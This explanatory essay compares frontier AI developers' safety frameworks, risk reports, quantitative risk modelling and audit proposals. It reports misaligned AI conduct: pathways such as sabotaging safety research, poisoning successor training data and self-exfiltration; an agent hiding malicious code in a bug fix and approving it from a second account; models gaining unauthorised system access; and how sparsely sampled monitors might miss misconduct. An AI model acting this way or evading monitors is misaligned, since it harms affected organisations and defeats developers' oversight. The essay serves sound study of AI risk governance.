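Anthropic no longer promises to stop if its safeguards are not ready. Since February 2026 it has separated its own plans from the measures it thinks the whole industry should take, and it says of those measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". For the known-weapons threshold, it commits to maintaining at least its existing protections. These include classifiers (smaller models that screen requests and replies), limits on who can be exempted from the classifiers, rewards for people who report ways around them, and security controls. For automated research, it plans to log and analyse all its critical development work. It still commits to delaying a highly capable model in certain situations, for example if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one and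 it can't yet make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained.

OpenAI's rule is simpler. Its *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says that a model at High could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while one at Critical could create unprecedented ones. The April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* forbids OpenAI from releasing a High model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A Critical model needs adequate safeguards during development, even if OpenAI has no plans to release it. The company has separate "research categories" for dangers it does not yet know how to test well. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* gives as examples a model that copies itself, deliberately does badly in tests or gets round safety mechanisms. A critical commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, points out that the framework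 contains very little about the tests and does not settle how OpenAI would respond to Critical capabilities. The Astra announcement supplied part of that response sixteen months later, but only for one model.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework relies on "early warning" tests that should raise an alert before a model reaches a Critical Capability Level. After an alert, the company draws up a response plan. If the model reaches the level, staff write a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, and the company can't release the model for general use until one of its governance bodies finds the case adequate. For models that could speed up AI research, the company extends this review to large-scale internal use, since a model can do much of that work without being released.

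These differences affect which dangers get a formal decision. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have thresholds for cyberattacks, but Anthropic does not. Google DeepMind also has a threshold for harmful manipulation. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that OpenAI stopped treating such manipulation as a critical risk in 2025. The same model could therefore trigger a response at one company but not at another. At all three, the final decision normally belongs to people inside the company that wants to release the model. Anthropic makes a partial exception when it justifies going ahead largely on the ground that other companies' models are just as dangerous. In that case, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the directors, must both approve.

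### From system cards to risk reports

For several years, developers reported most of their test results in system cards, which they publish when they release a model and which also describe the safeguards. This information is enough when the results are far below a threshold. When the results are close to it, readers also need to know how the scores, the safeguards and the remaining weaknesses combine, and whether the developer thinks the overall result is acceptable.

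Anthropic began to write such arguments because its tests no longer settled the question. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote a trial report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, on the models of summer 2025 and concluded that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions was "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic (2026) explained on its policy's web page that, by February 2026, ruling out that a model had reached the threshold for automated research had come to require assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". The company had therefore promised a report on the risk of sabotage for every model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. Later that month it rewrote the policy to require a risk report every three to six months, covering all its publicly available models and some internal ones.

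A risk report has to cover more than a system card. For each threat, Anthropic must describe the evidence and the safeguards, judge the residual risk, and explain whether the benefits justify it. It must also review its earlier practice and report where it departed from what it had described. This review can bring out embarrassing facts that would have no natural place in a document about a single new model. According to a security blog's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 report that traffic from the outside workers who rate its models' answers had run for eleven months without the classifiers that block help with biological weapons.

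Internal experts draft the report, colleagues criticise it, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve it. Anthropic must get outside review only in limited circumstances, mainly when the report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version omits important information.

### The argument about misalignment in August 2026

The August report is 186 pages long, and its longest argument is about misalignment. The report, as thezvi quotes it, defines a model's computation as misaligned if it can influence what the model does and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the principles Anthropic has set for the model. Honest mistakes do not count. The worry is that a model with wide access to an organisation's systems could use that access to make a later catastrophe much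 more likely.

Anthropic lists eight ways this could happen. A model could quietly put less effort into safety research or sabotage particular projects. It could plant hidden weaknesses in code, or corrupt the data for training its successors. It could copy itself to computers outside the company, or run unnoticed on computers inside it. It could also undermine research at other AI developers or decisions in major governments.

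Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) of August then makes eight main claims:

1. The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning that they could not easily reason or act against their overseers without leaving signs.
2. The expected harm from known misalignment is low.
3. Unknown misalignment that is severe and pervasive, so that it would appear across a broad range of situations, is very unlikely.
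4. The expected harm from unknown severe misalignment that appears only in particular contexts is low.
5. Safeguards are likely to prevent catastrophic harm from the misalignment in claims 2 and 4.
6. They are only somewhat likely to prevent it if the misalignment is unknown and pervasive.
7. The eight pathways cover the threat well enough.
8. The risk that somebody deliberately makes a model misaligned is low.

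The evidence for claim 1 is that the models are bad at solving problems without writing out their reasoning, at leaving things out of that reasoning, and at disguising their actions. Most of the other claims depend on this one. If a model cannot hide misconduct, the absence of any observed serious misconduct is good evidence that there is little of it. Anthropic bases claim 3 on its experience with earlier models, experiments in which researchers deliberately trained models to misbehave, the nature of the current models' training, and direct tests of their behaviour. It is less confident about claim 4, because a fault that appears only in rare circumstances is easier to miss.

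Claim 5 depends largely on monitoring. Anthropic argues that a model would probably need more than one attempt to do serious damage, that some of those attempts would be monitored, and that staff would then notice and respond. How well this works varies with the share of activity that the monitor examines. According to the security blog's commentary, one monitor samples 25 percent of consequential actions by the most common coding agents. If each attempt has an independent 25 percent chance of being sampled, the chance that the monitor examines at least one of ten is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or 94 percent. For other internal traffic in which the model uses tools, the sampling rate is 0.2 percent, which lowers that chance to 2 percent. Other monitors overlap with this one, so the true chances are higher, but a monitor can also examine a harmful attempt and fail to flag it.

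To combine the claims, Anthropic divides the risk into three kinds of misalignment. For each kind, it multiplies the probability that the misalignment exists, the expected harm if it does, and the fraction of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. It then adds the three products. Anthropic states the inputs in words such as "low" and "somewhat likely". The figures in this table are invented to show how the inputs affect the total, and they count a full catastrophe as 1.

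| Kind of misalignment | Anthropic's claims | Probability × harm × fraction not prevented | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Harm low (2), likely prevented (5) | 1 × 0.0001 × 0.2 | 0.00002 |
| Unknown, pervasive | Very unlikely (3), somewhat likely prevented (6) | 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.5 | 0.0005 |
| Unknown, in particular contexts | Expected harm low (4), likely prevented (5) | 0.05 × 0.02 × 0.2 | 0.0002 |

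The total is 0.00072, or about 7 in 10,000, and more than two-thirds of it comes from the kind of misalignment that Anthropic considers very unlikely. The three rows are not independent, because they all rely on claim 1. If that claim is wrong and the models can hide what they do, unknown faults become more probable and safeguards become less effective. If pervasive misalignment then has a probability of 5 percent and safeguards miss 90 percent of the harm, while the context-dependent kind has a probability of 10 percent and safeguards miss 60 percent, the total rises to 0.0057, about eight times as much.

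Claims 7 and 8 deal with risks outside the table, and thezvi points out that if the risk from deliberately created misalignment is "low", the total risk can't be "very low", because adding the other risks can only increase it.

Anthropic had rated the misalignment risk "very low" in February. In April, when it assessed Mythos Preview, a forerunner of Mythos 5, it called the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". In August it raised the rating to "low", mainly because of a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. AISI had asked Mythos 5 to capture a flag in a simulated network, with the model's usual safeguards against cyberattacks switched off and internet access deliberately left on. In nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting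 incident* (2026). In the most serious case, as the security blog describes it, an agent tried to hide malicious code in a genuine bug fix to a public software project, and used a second account to approve the change.

When Anthropic published the report, it had not yet seen AISI's records of the runs. It wrote that its arguments probably still supported "very low" but that it was choosing "low" because it had become less certain. That was a sensible response to a surprise, and Anthropic deserves credit for not waiting until the investigation ended. But it set the higher rating by judgement instead of deriving it from the eight claims, and the steps of the rating scale have no stated numerical meaning.

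### When a test finds nothing

The main objection to capability tests is that failing to find an ability does not prove it is absent. Part of the difficulty is statistical, because a model that fails every attempt in a test may still succeed often enough to be useful to a criminal who keeps trying. Say a model attacks a simulated hospital network 60 times and fails every time. If its true success rate were 5 percent, it would still fail all 60 attempts in about 4.6 percent of tests (0.95⁶⁰), so the result barely rules out a rate that high. At that rate, a gang that made 50 attempts would have a 92 percent chance of getting in.

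Larger samples would fix that problem, but they would not help if the testers had failed to draw out the model's full abilities. In October 2024 Anthropic acknowledged that some of its tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, including step-by-step reasoning and picking the best of several attempts, but judged that the tests were unlikely to have missed much. Users may also discover better techniques months after the model is released and the developer's results are published. A model that recognised a test could also deliberately do badly in it. Anthropic says in the limitations of its August report that models may recognise tests more often, and have stronger covert capabilities, than it believes.

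Developers reply first that they can put more effort into eliciting a model's capabilities. Anthropic's original policy set aside a fixed 1 percent of computing power for this. Since 2024 it has aimed to match the effort it expects from real adversaries. This is a better standard in principle, because what matters is how well an attacker could use the model. But it is harder for outsiders to check than a percentage, because it depends on the company's own estimate of its adversaries.

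A wide safety margin would allow for some abilities that tests miss. Anthropic's first policy called for a sixfold margin in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with the efficiency of algorithms. A model that passed its tests should have stayed below the threshold even if developers scaled it up six times. In 2024, Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish this margin, and that its techniques could not predict one with confidence. It replaced the figure with informal estimates. OpenAI has used a cruder method that may work better. Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*, reported that the company began planning in December 2025 as though its new models could pose a High risk. In August 2026, it acted on Astra because it could not exclude the Critical level. Under this approach, a developer has to show that a model lacks an ability before omitting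 the safeguards. The developer will sometimes add protections that it didn't need, but it no longer has to treat a failure to find an ability as proof that the model lacks it.

Repeating tests also helps, if the developer has time to do them well. Anthropic originally tested every three months, but extended the interval to six because the shorter one had led its teams to put frequency ahead of quality. Repeating a search for past incidents can also find cases that the first search missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a scan of about 141,000 test transcripts found three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. A fourth case was in a set of transcripts that the scan had missed. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. The wider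 search provides much stronger evidence than the first, though it also depends on the scan's ability to recognise an incident.

None of these replies helps when a model passes nearly every test. The scores then show that the model can do the tasks, but not how much more it could do. Anthropic was in this position with automated research in February 2026, when it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reported that by August Anthropic still thought its models were below the threshold, but was less confident because its best internal tests were barely keeping up with the models' abilities.

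Anthropic anticipates this for misalignment in its policy. Early safety arguments can rely on what a model is unable to do, but later ones will need evidence about what the model tends to do and whether anyone would catch it. Tendencies are harder to test than abilities. A single break-in shows that a model can break into a network, but nine bad runs out of 43, with safeguards off and open internet access, do not show how often the same model would misbehave in an ordinary week of work inside the company.

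## The case for measured risk and explicit tolerances

Under the usual frameworks, a developer adds safeguards when its model crosses a capability threshold, but nobody has to calculate how much risk remains. Murray, Quarks and colleagues argue in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) that developers therefore cannot show that their safeguards are sufficient. Most of the researchers making this argument work at or with SaferAI, a non-profit organisation, and they want AI developers to follow the example of nuclear power and aviation. Each developer would state the most risk it will accept, estimate the risk its model poses and compare the two, because without both figures the company alone decides what counts as acceptable.

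### What aviation and nuclear power do

The US Federal Aviation Administration sets an explicit tolerance for aircraft failures, which manufacturers must meet. Failures that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and landing safely must happen less than once in a billion flight hours. At that rate, a plane flying nonstop would have one about every 114,000 years. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) contrast this with the implicit tolerances of AI developers, which outsiders can only guess from the safeguards a company chooses. They think regulators should eventually set the limit for AI through a democratic process. Until then, they want developers to publish their own.

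Nobody can test a plane for a billion hours, so engineers calculate its failure rate from the failure rates of its parts. Suppose a plane loses control only if three hydraulic systems fail in the same hour, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in that hour. If the failures are independent, the chance of all three is 0.001³, or one in a billion. But if a fire that cuts all three hydraulic lines breaks out once in a million flight hours, the true rate is about a thousand times the limit.

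In 1975, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, the first large-scale calculation of this kind. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, take inspiration from it but warn that the method assumes engineers can list in advance most of the ways a system might fail. That assumption is reasonable for a reactor with known components, but much less so for a model that millions of people use for their own purposes.

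*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) compares nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations. All five combine estimated probabilities with fixed requirements that a system must meet regardless of those estimates. AI developers can offer few such guarantees, because they train their models on data instead of designing each part, and they cannot fully explain why a model behaves as it does. This weakens the comparison with reactors, where risk estimates supplement strong engineering guarantees. For an AI model, the risk estimate would have to provide most of the evidence that the model is safe.

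### From a harm to a number

In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) would describe the earlier example of a criminal gang that wants to break into hospital networks with four quantities: how many groups try, how many attempts each makes in a year, how likely an attempt is to succeed, and how much damage a success does. The chance of success is the most complicated, so they split it into steps with a method similar to a fault tree. A fault tree works backwards from the harm to the combinations of events that could cause it, while an event tree works forwards from a first event to its possible outcomes.

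Say the gang can get into the network either by tricking an employee, which works 20 percent of the time, or by exploiting a software flaw, which works 10 percent of the time. Only one of these has to work, so its chance of getting in is 1 − (0.8 × 0.9), or 28 percent. It must then lock the hospital's files before anyone notices, which it manages 25 percent of the time. The whole attack therefore succeeds 0.28 × 0.25, or 7 percent, of the time.

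If an AI model raises the gang's chance of exploiting a flaw from 10 to 40 percent, its chance of getting in rises to 52 percent, and the attack succeeds 13 percent of the time. The risk has not quite doubled, although the gang is four times as likely to exploit a flaw. If the hospital then improves its monitoring, so that the gang finishes unnoticed only 10 percent of the time, the attack's chance of success drops to about 5 percent, lower than before the gang had the model. For this reason, Murray and colleagues call capabilities a source of risk and object when developers treat them as the risk itself.

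But the calculation goes wrong if the model helps with several steps and the assessor counts only one. Suppose the model also raises the chance of tricking an employee to 40 percent and the chance of finishing unnoticed to 50 percent. With the original monitoring, the attack now succeeds 32 percent of the time. Jackson and colleagues expect abilities to rise together like this, yet most current risk models treat the steps as independent. Checking for connections takes a lot of work, since even ten quantities form 45 pairs. Assessors can represent the connections with a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes in which each event's probability depends on the events that feed into it. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes using such networks to turn verbal thresholds into measurable ones. These networks need many more estimates, and the number can grow exponentially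 as the diagram becomes more complex.

Most of the estimates have to come from experts, because there are few records of harm caused with AI. Murray and colleagues use a structured procedure to limit the influence of the most outspoken expert. Each expert estimates alone, the group discusses the differences, and everyone may then revise their figures before the researchers combine them. For every quantity, the experts give a lowest and a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies within the range. To connect these estimates with capability tests, the researchers ask the experts what the value would be if a particular test task were the hardest one the model could do. A Monte Carlo simulation then draws thousands of values from the ranges and calculates the risk for each draw, which gives a spread of possible risks instead of a single figure.

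A single risk model can take up to a month of part-time work from experts in both AI and the field in question, and few people have both kinds of expertise. To test whether reviewers were paying attention, Murray and colleagues falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three. This is encouraging, but only one expert was tested, and noticing a planted error is easier than estimating an unknown probability correctly.

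*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* describes SaferAI's largest trial of the method, which covers nine kinds of cyberattack. Nine human experts estimated the effect of AI on one of them. For the other eight, the researchers had language models simulate cybersecurity experts, and a human expert checked for implausible values. In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI systems of the time increased the estimated risk. The human experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and their disagreement grew as the test tasks became harder. The simulated experts gave lower estimates of total risk than the humans, with less uncertainty, which is worrying in a tool for assessing risk. The researchers advise against using the exact numbers for decisions yet.

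### A worked example

Suppose people try to use a model for a serious attack 50 times a year. In 10 percent of these attempts, the model supplies a step they could not have managed without it, and 2 percent of those attempts succeed. The expected number of serious events is 50 × 0.1 × 0.02, or 0.1 a year. These figures are illustrative, as are the low and high ones in the table.

| Estimate | Attempts per year | Model supplies the missing step | Attempt then succeeds | Serious events per year |
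|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10 | 2% | 0.5% | 0.001 |
| Central | 50 | 10% | 2% | 0.1 |
| High | 200 | 30% | 5% | 3 |

The central estimate is one serious event every ten years, with a low estimate of one every thousand years and a high estimate of three every year. The high estimate is 3,000 times the low one, although no single input varies by more than a factor of 20.

Even so, a range this wide is sometimes enough to decide whether a model is acceptable. If the developer tolerates one event in 10,000 years, even the lowest estimate is ten times too high, and the model needs better safeguards before release. But if the developer tolerates one event in 100 years (0.01 a year), the range cannot show whether the model is acceptable, because the low estimate is well within the tolerance while the central estimate is ten times too high and the high estimate is 300 times too high.

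It is more useful for comparing safeguards. Identity checks might halve the number of attempts, while a filter might block 90 percent of the model's help. The filter would leave a tenth of the risk and the checks would leave half, whichever row of the table is closest to the truth. Jackson and colleagues think agreement on such rankings may matter more for decisions than an accurate total. The table also shows where better evidence would be useful. The number of attempts is the most uncertain input, and the developer could narrow the estimate by searching its own usage records.

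The full range is probably too wide, because all three inputs are unlikely to be at their lowest or highest together. If each pair of low and high values marks a 90 percent range, and the inputs are independent and follow lognormal distributions (a common choice for quantities that vary by large factors), 90 percent of simulated results fall between about 0.005 and 0.6 events a year. This range spans a factor of about 100 instead of 3,000, but it still includes the tolerance of 0.01. It would be wider if the inputs rose together, which may well happen, since a more capable model could attract more criminals and help each of them more. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method leaves out the connection between the number of attackers and their chance of success.

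A cautious developer would compare its tolerance with an estimate near the top of the range. Jackson and colleagues recommend conservative estimates for enforcing limits, and accept rougher ones for choosing between safeguards. They also warn that many current models give only a lower bound on the risk, because nobody can model every route to harm. A developer whose five chosen scenarios add up to 0.005 events a year has not shown that the total is below 0.01.

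### Risk indicators, control indicators and safety cases

Engineers can't reconvene a panel of experts every time they change a model, so Campos and colleagues translate the tolerance into pairs of measurements. A key risk indicator measures something that drives the risk, usually a model's score on a test. A key control indicator measures how well the safeguards work. In their fictional example, a developer whose model scores 60 percent on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, must protect the model to a specified security level. That protection is meant to keep the chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1 percent a year.

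The worked example shows how the two indicators depend on each other. With 50 attempts a year and a 2 percent success rate, a tolerance of 0.01 events a year means the model can supply the missing step in at most 1 percent of attempts. If tests show that it would do so in 10 percent without safeguards, the safeguards must block 90 percent of that help. If its successor would do so in 40 percent, they must block 97.5 percent. The tolerance and the model's measured ability therefore determine how much protection the developer must provide. Under the proposal from Campos and colleagues, a developer that can't reach the required figure must pause development until it can.

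This is clearly better than a promise of "appropriate safeguards", but the control figure is hard to measure. A filter may block 97.5 percent of the tricks that testers know and still fail against a new one. Campos and colleagues concede that current methods can't reliably link capabilities to risks. Control is hardest to measure for models that might act against their developers' wishes. For these models, the indicator would have to measure something like how much of a model's internal workings researchers can explain, and in early 2025 no method of that kind provided strong assurance for large language models.

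A safety case organises such evidence into an argument. It starts from a claim, such as that a model is acceptably safe for general release, and divides it into smaller claims until each one rests on evidence that a reader can examine. The argument might be that the model can't do serious harm, that safeguards would stop it, or that it is unlikely to try. Anthropic's eight claims about misalignment have much the same structure. The format makes it easy to see which claims the conclusion depends on, but the conclusion can be much less certain than each claim. If a case needs ten independent claims to be true and its authors are 99 percent sure of each, they should be only about 90 percent sure of the conclusion. To be 99 percent sure of the conclusion, they would need to be about 99.9 percent sure of every claim.

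A safety case can also leave out a route to harm because nobody thought of it. Touzet and colleagues argue that safety cases cannot replace risk models, because they don't try to cover every scenario and don't estimate likelihood or severity. But the two work well together, since a safety case usually has to claim that the developer has found the main hazards, and a thorough set of scenarios is the natural evidence for that claim.

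### How twelve frameworks scored

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed for SaferAI how close twelve developers' written frameworks come to this standard. They scored each framework from 0 to 100 percent on each of 65 weighted criteria based on the work of Campos and colleagues, and gave supporting quotations, reasons and suggestions for improvement with each score. Wording such as "we will" scored higher than "we may consider". Two researchers divided up the initial scoring, and two others checked it for consistency.

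Overall scores ranged from 8 to 34 percent, with a median of 18 percent. Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, followed by OpenAI with 33. G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, scored 24 percent, Meta 21 and Google DeepMind 20. Microsoft and Amazon each scored 18 percent, xAI and NVIDIA 16, Magic 11, Naver 10 and Cohere 8. Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company matching the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median.

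| Part of the framework | Lowest | Median | Highest | Best of all twelve combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 7% | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 5% | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
| Treating risks | 5% | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Governance | 7% | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |
| Overall | 8% | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) | 54% |

Banks and airlines worked out long ago how to set up risk committees and audits, so an AI company could improve its governance score largely by copying them. Methods for analysing AI risk are harder to copy from others. In the last column, the best practices of all twelve companies combined score only 39 percent on risk analysis, which suggests that some of the methods do not exist yet.

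Nine of the twelve companies scored zero for processes to discover previously unidentified kinds of risk, and the other three scored at most 10 percent. Their frameworks concentrate on familiar dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. A new kind of danger might therefore go unnoticed until it caused harm, however well a company tested for the familiar ones.

All twelve companies scored below 25 percent for defining a risk tolerance, and none stated one as a combination of probability and severity. OpenAI came closer than most by counting harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, but it does not say what probability of such harm it would accept. No company explained how it arrived at its tolerance. None scored above 10 percent for setting numerical targets for its safeguards against misuse, such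 as a maximum success rate for attempts to bypass them.

Few frameworks appoint anyone independent to challenge management. The median score for having an executive risk officer was zero. Only Anthropic, with its Responsible Scaling Officer, scored above 25 percent, and Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether that officer makes the risky decisions or challenges them. Seven companies scored zero for internal audit. Microsoft scored highest, at 50 percent, because it places its framework under the company's existing internal audit. The framework does not make clear whether the auditors would examine the AI risks or only the paperwork.

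Several companies also measure their risk relative to that of competitors. Meta's threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, and Google DeepMind compares its models with those already widely available. Suppose one company sets a level of risk, and five others in turn each accept 10 percent more than the one before. The last accepts 61 percent more risk than the first company, though each can truthfully call its own addition small. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, defends relative standards by pointing out that fixed ones could put a cautious company at a disadvantage while its rivals carry on. That is a real problem, but an explicit tolerance would at least show how far the whole industry had moved.

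The scores are based on companies' written frameworks, not their conduct, so a company with excellent private practices but a short framework would score badly, and a company could score well without keeping any of its promises. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, despite committing in its framework to share test results. They also scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, so a threshold set far too high could earn full marks. Choosing between a score of 25 percent and one of 50 percent is partly a matter of judgement. SaferAI wrote the standard, applied it, and helped G42 write the framework that came third. It disclosed this and published its reasons for every score, so readers can check them, but a low score partly reflects how far a company's framework differs from SaferAI's own view of good practice.

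SaferAI scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which the company has since replaced, and does not appear to have published scores for the new version. The nearest recent equivalent is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which uses evidence up to 3 June 2026. It grades companies' conduct as well as their documents, so its grades are not comparable with SaferAI's percentages. None of the nine companies earned more than a C+, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). Anthropic ranked first, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The Future of Life Institute found that five large developers had published fuller frameworks, but that these sometimes still lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clarity about who decides, so some of the gaps SaferAI found remain.

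### Are the numbers only guesses?

Critics object that a calculation based on guesses is still a guess, even if decimal places make it look more certain. Many people who build risk models share this worry. Jackson and colleagues held a workshop with 22 experts, some of whom doubted that detailed models were worth building with the data available. More detail can create a false sense of accuracy, because the result may depend heavily on assumptions that nobody can support. Touzet and colleagues warn about "quantitative bias", the habit of trusting numbers too much because they seem precise. For example, a board that would question a rating of "low" might accept "0.1 events a year" without asking how it was calculated.

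Estimates of rare catastrophes are also very hard to check. An insurer can compare a flood model with decades of flood records, but AI developers have no such record of catastrophes and are trying to prevent them. If the true rate in the worked example were 0.1 events a year, there would still be a 5 percent chance of thirty years without any. Developers replace their models long before that, so experience can't confirm a low estimate. It can rule out the highest estimates fairly soon. At a rate of three events a year, only about 5 percent of years would pass without one, so a single year without an event is evidence against an estimate that high, provided that somebody would have noticed an event.

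Supporters of measurement reply that a verbal rating rests on the same guesses. A manager who calls the risk "low" has also assumed something about how many people will try, how much the model will help them and how often they will succeed, but has not written it down. Two committee members can agree on "low" when one means 0.1 events a year and the other means 0.001. If they write down their inputs, they may discover that one expects 200 attempts a year and the other expects 10, and they can check the usage records. Murray and colleagues add that a forecast of a "significant" increase in harm is almost impossible to prove wrong. Somebody can check a forecast of a tenfold increase in damage against the next year's losses.

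This is a convincing answer to people who prefer verbal ratings. But it does not show that the numbers are good enough to justify a release, and they aren't when the tolerance falls in the middle of the range. A developer that wants to release its model can also choose inputs that give a low estimate. In the worked example, 20 attempts a year, a 5 percent chance that the model supplies the missing step and a 1 percent chance of success are all plausible inputs, and together they give exactly 0.01 events a year, which just meets the tolerance. An outsider could challenge each input, which would be impossible with a rating of "low", but only if the developer disclosed them. Touzet and colleagues suggest that regulators set a tolerance in advance, require developers to model their risks, and compare the results with the tolerance after independent experts have audited the risk models.

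## The case for outside audit

A risk estimate can come out just within the developer's tolerance without anyone lying. The people who choose the inputs have spent months building the model, may own shares in the company, and know that a competitor is about to release something similar, so convenient figures tend to look reasonable to them. Advocates of outside audit conclude that an organisation that profits from a release should not be the only judge of its risk. They want an audit, in which someone who did not build or run the system or organisation examines it against stated criteria.

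Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) make this argument at length for frontier developers in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They point out that AI systems get less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food. In their view, publishing more information would not be enough, because some relevant details are rightly confidential and others take an expert to interpret. Financial auditors deal with the same problem by reading confidential records and publishing a conclusion that outsiders can rely on. Several of the 48 authors work for organisations that test, certify or insure AI systems, and would probably get more work if companies took their advice, but their point about incentives would hold regardless of who made it.

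### From internal auditors to outside ones

An influential early proposal put the auditors inside the company. In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), Inioluwa Deborah Raji, Andrew Smart and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, observed that outside auditors usually had to wait until a product was on sale and could then test it only as a customer would. An internal auditor could read the design documents, question the engineers and warn of problems before launch. Under their proposal, the auditors would set the audit's scope, map the people and components involved, collect the documents, test the system, and then consider whether the remaining risk justified going ahead.

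Internal auditors get this access because they are employees, which is also why outsiders may not believe them. Raji and her colleagues recognised this problem and saw internal audit as a complement to outside scrutiny. Brundage and colleagues consider internal audit alone too dependent on the company to give credible assurance, and they want to give outsiders the kind of access that the 2020 proposal reserved for staff. Most arguments since then have been about how much of that access companies will grant, and on what terms.

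### What auditors examine

The retail chain could hire an auditor to test the ranking tool itself by running old applications through it and comparing the selection rates. New York City requires a similar test every year for some automated hiring tools. The result is concrete, and another auditor could repeat the test. But the result applies only to that version of the tool and that set of applicants, and the test doesn't cover the interview chatbot or anything else the chain uses.

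The chain could instead have its management process certified against ISO/IEC 42001. ISO writes the standard but does not issue certificates. A separate certification body reads the chain's documents, then interviews staff and inspects a sample of records. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter check every year.

Sampling finds common faults much more reliably than rare ones. Suppose the chain has 30 assessment files and the auditor opens five at random. If 14 of the 30 have a bias rating that rests only on the vendor's word, the auditor has a 97 percent chance of seeing at least one. If only two do, the chance is 31 percent. The auditor must also recognise the rating as a fault, and under 42001 the chain sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. Anthropic obtained a 42001 certificate in January 2025. Its customers can infer that it has a policy, assigned responsibilities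 and regular reviews for its AI systems, but they learn very little about how dangerous its models are.

An auditor can also check whether the evidence supports an organisation's claims about risk, such as Anthropic's eight claims about misalignment. This is closest to what the public wants to know, but it only works if the claims are precise enough to be proved wrong. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that developers' claims about losing control of AI are too general for anyone to verify or disprove cleanly, and that no company's public claims cover all the important questions. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but wrote the essay in a personal capacity, would rather have outside investigators produce new evidence, as scientists do, than check off claims in a safety case.

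Brundage and colleagues want audits of frontier developers to cover systems, processes and claims together, because an auditor who examines only one part of a company can easily draw the wrong conclusion about the whole. A developer may have a stronger model that only its staff use, or a version with different safeguards for a government agency. Testing the public model would reveal neither, but records of computing power might, because a large undisclosed training run would leave a gap in them.

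### What access lets auditors detect

An auditor with the most basic access can only send the model queries and read the answers, as any customer could. If the model does not explain how to grow a pathogen, this auditor cannot tell whether it lacks the information, was trained to refuse, or had its answer blocked by a filter. If the developer switches off the filters and shows the model's written reasoning, the auditor can begin to tell these apart. With access to the weights, the auditor can retrain the model to stop refusing and then test whether it can give a correct explanation.

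None of this shows how the company behaves. To assess that, an auditor needs documents, logs and conversations with staff. An outsider with employee-like access can use the company's internal tools and may find a test result that nobody thought to mention. They can also test safeguards that customers never encounter. METR's *Updates* list two such exercises from 2026. In one, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking the systems that monitor AI agents inside Anthropic. In the other, a second METR employee did the same at OpenAI with a colleague from Redwood Research, a safety organisation. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities.

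To show how much confidence an audit deserves, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

| Level | Typical length and access | What auditors can detect | What they can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions, control over filters, some documents and interviews | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that take skilled elicitation; practice that differs from the paperwork | $300,000 to $600,000 |
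| AAL-2, moderate | Months; some access to model internals, plus logs, computing records and staff in several departments | Sloppy practice; a favourable selection of test results | Faults in whatever they did not sample; determined concealment | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Years; full access to every model and the authority to examine anything | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception; tampered hardware | Several million dollars a year |
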